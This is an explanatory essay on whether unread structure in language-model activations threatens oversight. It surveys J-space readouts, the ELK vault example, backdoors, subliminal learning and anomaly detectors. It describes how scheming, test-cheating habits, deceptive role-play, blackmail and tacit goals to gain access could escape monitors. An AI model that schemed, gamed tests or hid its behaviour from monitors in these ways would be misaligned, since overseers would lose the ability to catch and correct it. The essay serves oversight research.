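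Planting an objective in a model can also teach it the words an auditor will look for. The model with the hidden objective had trained on documents about an invented study of biases in reward models, so it had already learned words for its own motive. A model that developed the same habits from rewards alone might have no such words for a J-lens readout or an NLA description to show.

Natural cases such as the Russian replies, which nobody planted, avoid this problem, but nobody knows how many similar faults the same audit missed. Bazzani and Mossing used facts that weren't planted but had known answers, such as the native language of an essay's author. A small Qwen model, asked in 32 different ways, nearly always identified these facts more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text. This is good evidence that NLAs can reveal knowledge a model has but doesn't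 report when asked, though again only for properties researchers had thought of.

A test could avoid names by asking auditors to predict what a model will do. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which the task was to predict whether edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Predictions made with several tools that read activations, including NLAs, were no better than those made from the transcript alone.

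## When would unread structure endanger oversight?

Unread structure endangers oversight only if three premises hold together:

1. Some computation that matters for safety happens outside the legible part of the activations.
2. That computation changes what the model does.
3. It leaves too little trace in the legible part, or in the model's output, for an overseer to notice in time.

Each premise has some support on its own. There is much less evidence that all three hold for a harmful behaviour that nobody planted.

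### What the size of the remainder doesn't show

Suppose named concepts explain 10 percent of the variance in a model's activations. The other 90 percent could be mostly grammar and page layout, with no bearing on safety. It could also have almost no effect on behaviour, like the two dimensions that hold 90 percent of the variance at GPT-2's last layer. Even if it does affect behaviour, its computations may be detectable, because they can write their results into the legible part. This seems to happen when Claude answers two-step questions. When researchers held the legible part, called the J-space, fixed, the part of a concept outside it lost most of its effect.

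Unread structure may be dangerous even if it accounts for little of the variance. In a model with 4,096 dimensions that each have a variance of 1, a switch that is 10 on one token in 10,000 and 0 on all others would have a variance of about 0.0001 × 10² = 0.01, or 2.4 millionths of the total. A method that explained 99.9 percent of the variance could miss about 400 such switches, and any of them might trigger a harmful action.

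### Honesty that depends on unlisted directions

In one experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a list of named directions only partly explains a safety-relevant change in behaviour. The researchers cut off 10,000 task transcripts partway through and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer with reflections based on Anthropic's written principles for the model. It behaved more honestly in testing, even though they never asked it to reflect there.

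The researchers used two tests. In one, the model had to report on work in which an agent had faked a software bug. In the other, it played a professional whose instructions contained a hidden deceptive aim. The table gives average dishonesty scores, from 0 for full disclosure to 1 for outright deception. For the ablation, the researchers removed the J-lens vectors for words about ethics and reflection.

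| Test | Before training | After training | Before, with ablation | After, with ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting a faked bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Role with a deceptive aim | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

In the bug test, the ablation shrank the gap between the trained and untrained models from 0.18 to 0.03, so about five sixths of the improvement depended on the listed words. In the role-play test, the gap shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, so about three quarters of the improvement did not depend on those words. If training can make a model more honest without relying on the listed words, it can presumably make one less honest in the same way.

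But "something else" may still be readable. The role-play ablation covered only 63 words, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the rest of the effect may involve other words in the J-space or changes the lens doesn't capture. An overseer could read those other words but might not think to look for them.

The backdoors with three-digit triggers come closer to meeting all three premises, because they changed the model's behaviour and the tool that writes examples for directions never identified a trigger code. Researchers built these backdoors on purpose, so they show that the combination is possible, but not that ordinary training produces it.

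### Why the danger may be limited

The overlap between concepts is one reason for optimism. Kozlowski and Boutyline suggest that if axes such as true–false, good–bad and safe–dangerous lie in a small subspace, models could be easier to audit and control. An overseer could then monitor a few shared directions and detect many concepts, including some that nobody had listed.

Their figures give a rough idea of how well this might work. In the larger Llama model, three directions account for about a third of the variance among the 32 axes. An axis with a third of its squared length in that subspace has a cosine of 0.58 with the nearest direction in it. A monitor of the three directions would respond to such a concept but couldn't identify it, and it would miss any concept that lies almost entirely outside the subspace. The axes also come from the meanings of words. A model can represent "poison"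 as dangerous without planning anything dangerous, so a high reading wouldn't by itself indicate a harmful intention.

A stronger reason for optimism concerns scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers wouldn't accept. To scheme in an unfamiliar situation, a model has to work out who is watching, what they would object to and how to avoid their attention. These conclusions depend on the situation, so the model can't have memorised them and has to pass them to the later computations that use them. Claude seems to need the J-space for this kind of flexible reasoning, at least on two-step questions. Words such as "leverage" and "fake" should therefore appear in the readout when a model schemes in a new situation, as they did in the audits.

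I find this argument fairly convincing for plans that take several unwritten steps, though it extends a result about short factual questions to much more complicated behaviour.

### Harmful habits

Gurnee and colleagues concede a weakness in this argument. Claude performs many practised tasks without the J-space, and a harmful behaviour might become just as automatic if training reinforced it often enough. For example, a coding model might at first have to work out that a test checks only one output. After thousands of rewards for exploiting such tests, it might recognise them and take the shortcut without any intermediate step that the lens could show. They therefore don't claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient.

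A habit of this kind needs practice, which limits the danger. The practice leaves a record in the training transcripts, where overseers can look for it, and the habit is most likely to work in situations that resemble training. Flattery, overclaiming and cheating on tests are therefore more likely to become habits that don't show in the readout than an elaborate plan that the model carries out once. Practice also doesn't always keep a habit out of the readout. Deception words stayed common in the readout of the model trained to cheat at coding, though the documents it had read about cheating may explain that.

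### Translating what a model knows

A model may also represent something important in terms that don't match people's. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and picks a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences would protect the diamond, but others would let a thief take it and tamper with the camera so that the diamond still seemed to be there.

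To predict the video correctly, the system has to take the tampering into account, so in some sense it knows about it. The developers could train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal computation. But they can only provide reliable answers for situations that people understand. At least two kinds of reporter would fit those answers perfectly:

| What happens | Is the diamond there? | Reporter that translates the system's knowledge | Reporter that predicts what people would conclude |
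|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief visibly takes it | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video perfectly | No | No | Yes |

Only the first two rows can appear in the training data with reliable labels, so both reporters score the same in training. If people sometimes mislabel an example, the reporter that predicts their conclusions scores better, because it copies their mistakes.

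Translation can be difficult because the system may divide up the world differently than people do. It might represent what is at every point in space, whereas people think of the diamond as in the vault, in a thief's bag or out of the country. The translation is simple in this example, because one can find the point that contains the diamond and check which place it belongs to. But *ARC's first technical report* explains that, in general, learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's is the core difficulty.

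The same ambiguity affects tools that read activations. If researchers train a probe on obvious cases of tampering, it might learn to detect tampering itself or only the signs of it that people would notice. Natural language autoencoders start by imitating summaries written from the text alone, so they could learn to describe what a reader would infer.

Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that works even in the worst case. Their example shows that good answers on easy questions don't guarantee honest answers on hard ones, but not that the dishonest reporter is the likelier result. They consider it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate. Truth probes trained on easy questions have had mixed results on hard ones.

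### Goals with no direction of their own

Some goals may not correspond to any direction in a model's representations. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system can represent something tacitly, through the way it behaves, without storing it explicitly. Bacteria act as if they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, but this behavior comes from many separate responses to their surroundings, and no part of a bacterium represents that goal.

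The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because a search through many continuations gave that move a better average result. Researchers can find the program's estimate for each position, but the reason for the choice may not be represented in any single place.

A software agent might learn to retry blocked actions, request broad permissions, save passwords and keep processes running. Each habit could have an innocent use and be represented by a direction that people can interpret, but together the habits would make the agent act as if it were trying to gain access to more systems. Ablating a direction for "gain access" might not change this behaviour, because the behaviour wouldn't depend on such a direction.

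Tacit goals would be a serious problem for overseers who plan to list every feature and check that each is safe. They are less of a problem for overseers who watch what the agent does, because a consistent goal should produce a pattern over many actions. This only helps if someone notices the pattern before the agent does serious harm. It is also unclear how common tacit goals are in language models, where researchers have found explicit directions for many traits, including refusal.

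### Traits hidden in training data

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a language model can pass on a trait through data that appears unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls, had it generate number sequences, and filtered out any reference to the trait. They then fine-tuned a student, a copy of the same original model, on the numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Teachers with broadly harmful tendencies also passed those on, even after Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with negative associations.

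Gisler and colleagues tested whether ordinary sentences could have the same effect. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal and asked it to paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects, keeping only paraphrases that another model judged faithful. Student models trained on paraphrases from the teacher told to love dolphins chose dolphins 19 points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The effect was 11 points for eagles and under 4 for the three other animals tested. The increase was still 18 points when the sentences insulted dolphins, so reading the training data more carefully would hardly have helped anyone predict the preference.

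Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trace most of the effect to a single direction in the student. They compared two differences:

**v**(teacher) = average activation with the trait prompt − average with a neutral prompt

**v**(student) = average activation after training − average before training

The two became closely aligned during training. Resetting the student's component along **v**(student) to its value before training removed over half of the trait-related behaviour. Students hardly picked up the trait when the researchers ablated **v**(teacher) while the teacher was generating numbers.

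As a simplified example of how numbers can do this, suppose that pushing a model along its "cat" direction makes it say "cat" more often and, through an accident of its weights, write slightly more 7s. Filtering the output removes the mentions of cats but leaves the extra 7s. For a student with the same weights, moving along the "cat" direction is an easy way to match those 7s, and doing so also makes it favor cats in its answers. In a model with different weights, the "cat" direction might have no effect on 7s.

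The trait is therefore hard to read in the data but not necessarily in the student, where it has a direction and an ordinary name. An overseer who asked the student about cats would probably find it, but would first have to know to ask about cats. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that students can also pick up traits related to the teacher's, so testing only for the teacher's trait can miss effects. Searching the data for suspicious features may not help either. *Subliminal Learning as a Byproduct of Superposition* (2025) reports that such numbers activate new SAE features, but these are related to animals no more often than the features that control numbers activate.

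### How robust is subliminal learning?

Researchers disagree about how easily subliminal learning happens. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model by training a small addition of limited rank and leaving the original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. A student model trained to like wolves mentioned them in 50 percent of answers under the system prompt used in training, but in 13 percent with no system prompt. An audit that didn't use the training prompt could easily have missed the trait.

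Blank and colleagues also saw no effect when they trained all the weights, but Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did. A likely reason for the conflict is that different ranks need different learning rates and amounts of data, so one setting can make the effect seem to disappear. Tang and colleagues also found that the teacher and student don't have to be copies of the same model, although it helps a great deal:

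| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, with different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

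These students learned from numbers, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to damage the students' general language ability. Transfer was more consistent when the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next token. With this method, a preference for bears spread in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. Developers increasingly use this kind of training, so it may matter more than training on number sequences.

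Some of the signal in the numbers is how often each number comes first in the teacher's sequences. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only these frequencies, 40 to 92 percent of the effect remained in Pythia models and 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models. An overseer with a neutral teacher's output for comparison could detect such a difference in frequencies without knowing what it meant.

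### Checks that don't need a list of concepts

Overseers can also look for unread structure without naming it. For example, they can rebuild each activation from its named features alone, run the model on the result and see what changes. They have to use only a few features for each activation, because all the named directions together may span the whole space and could then reproduce any activation.

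The usual score for such a test, the share of the loss recovered, can hide the disappearance of a rare behaviour. Suppose the loss is 2.0 for the intact model, 8.0 with the activation ablated and 2.3 with the rebuilt activation:

(8.0 − 2.3) / (8.0 − 2.0) = 95 percent

Now suppose that rebuilding also removes a behaviour that occurs on one token in 10,000, and that this raises the loss on those tokens by 10. The average loss rises by only 0.001, and the share recovered falls from 95.00 to 94.98 percent, which nobody would notice. Averaging hides the removal, even though the behaviour is common enough to find. If it occurs at random, a sample of 30,000 tokens has a 95 percent chance of including it at least once.

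The rise from 2.0 to 2.3 is just as ambiguous. The rebuilt model could be slightly worse on every token, or it could be worse by 10 on 3 percent of tokens and unchanged on the rest. Comparing the two models token by token, starting with the largest differences, would help tell these cases apart. Overseers could also run both models through situations they care about, such as the blackmail test. If only the intact model attempted blackmail, the remainder might contain part of the cause, though overseers would have to rule out general damage from the rebuilding.

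Another check is to look for unusual activations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes this for the vault, where the aim is to tell whether the system predicts a video of the diamond for the normal reason or because someone will tamper with the camera. A simple detector records the mean *μ* and covariance Σ of activations on trusted examples, then measures how far a new activation *h* is from them:

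distance = √((*h* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*))

This measure accounts for how much each direction normally varies. A shift of 1 adds 0.1 along a direction with a standard deviation of 10, but 10 along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1. So unlike a variance share, the measure can detect a small change in a direction that normally varies little. Overseers could apply it to the remainder alone, so that unusual but readable content wouldn't trigger it.

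Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested a range of detectors on whole activations in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob. The trusted examples were easy questions with Alice-like names. The detectors had to flag Bob-like answers to harder questions, with names that weren't in the trusted examples. One detector counted SAE features that had never been active on trusted examples, a method that doesn't require labels for the features.

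The best average AUROC was 0.94 for a Mistral model and 0.79 for a Llama model, and no detector worked for every model and task. Both figures come from a method that could also use unlabelled test examples, which wouldn't be available the first time a problem arose. Even with an AUROC of 0.94, catching 90 percent of the anomalies would mean falsely flagging about 19 percent of normal cases, if the scores follow bell curves of equal width. The approach also misses harmful habits that are already present in the trusted examples, because they will look normal.

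Overseers who have already noticed a behaviour can work backwards to its cause. For a single output, they can use attribution graphs to estimate which earlier features contributed to it, including features nobody has named. For a whole trait, they can compare activations before and after training, as Blank and colleagues did. This works even for directions with no recognisable meaning. When Blank and colleagues steered teacher models along random directions, students trained on numbers the teachers generated still shifted the same way, although they showed no recognisable trait. An overseer could therefore use the comparison to detect that training had changed something, but would need to test the model's behaviour further to find out whether the change was dangerous.
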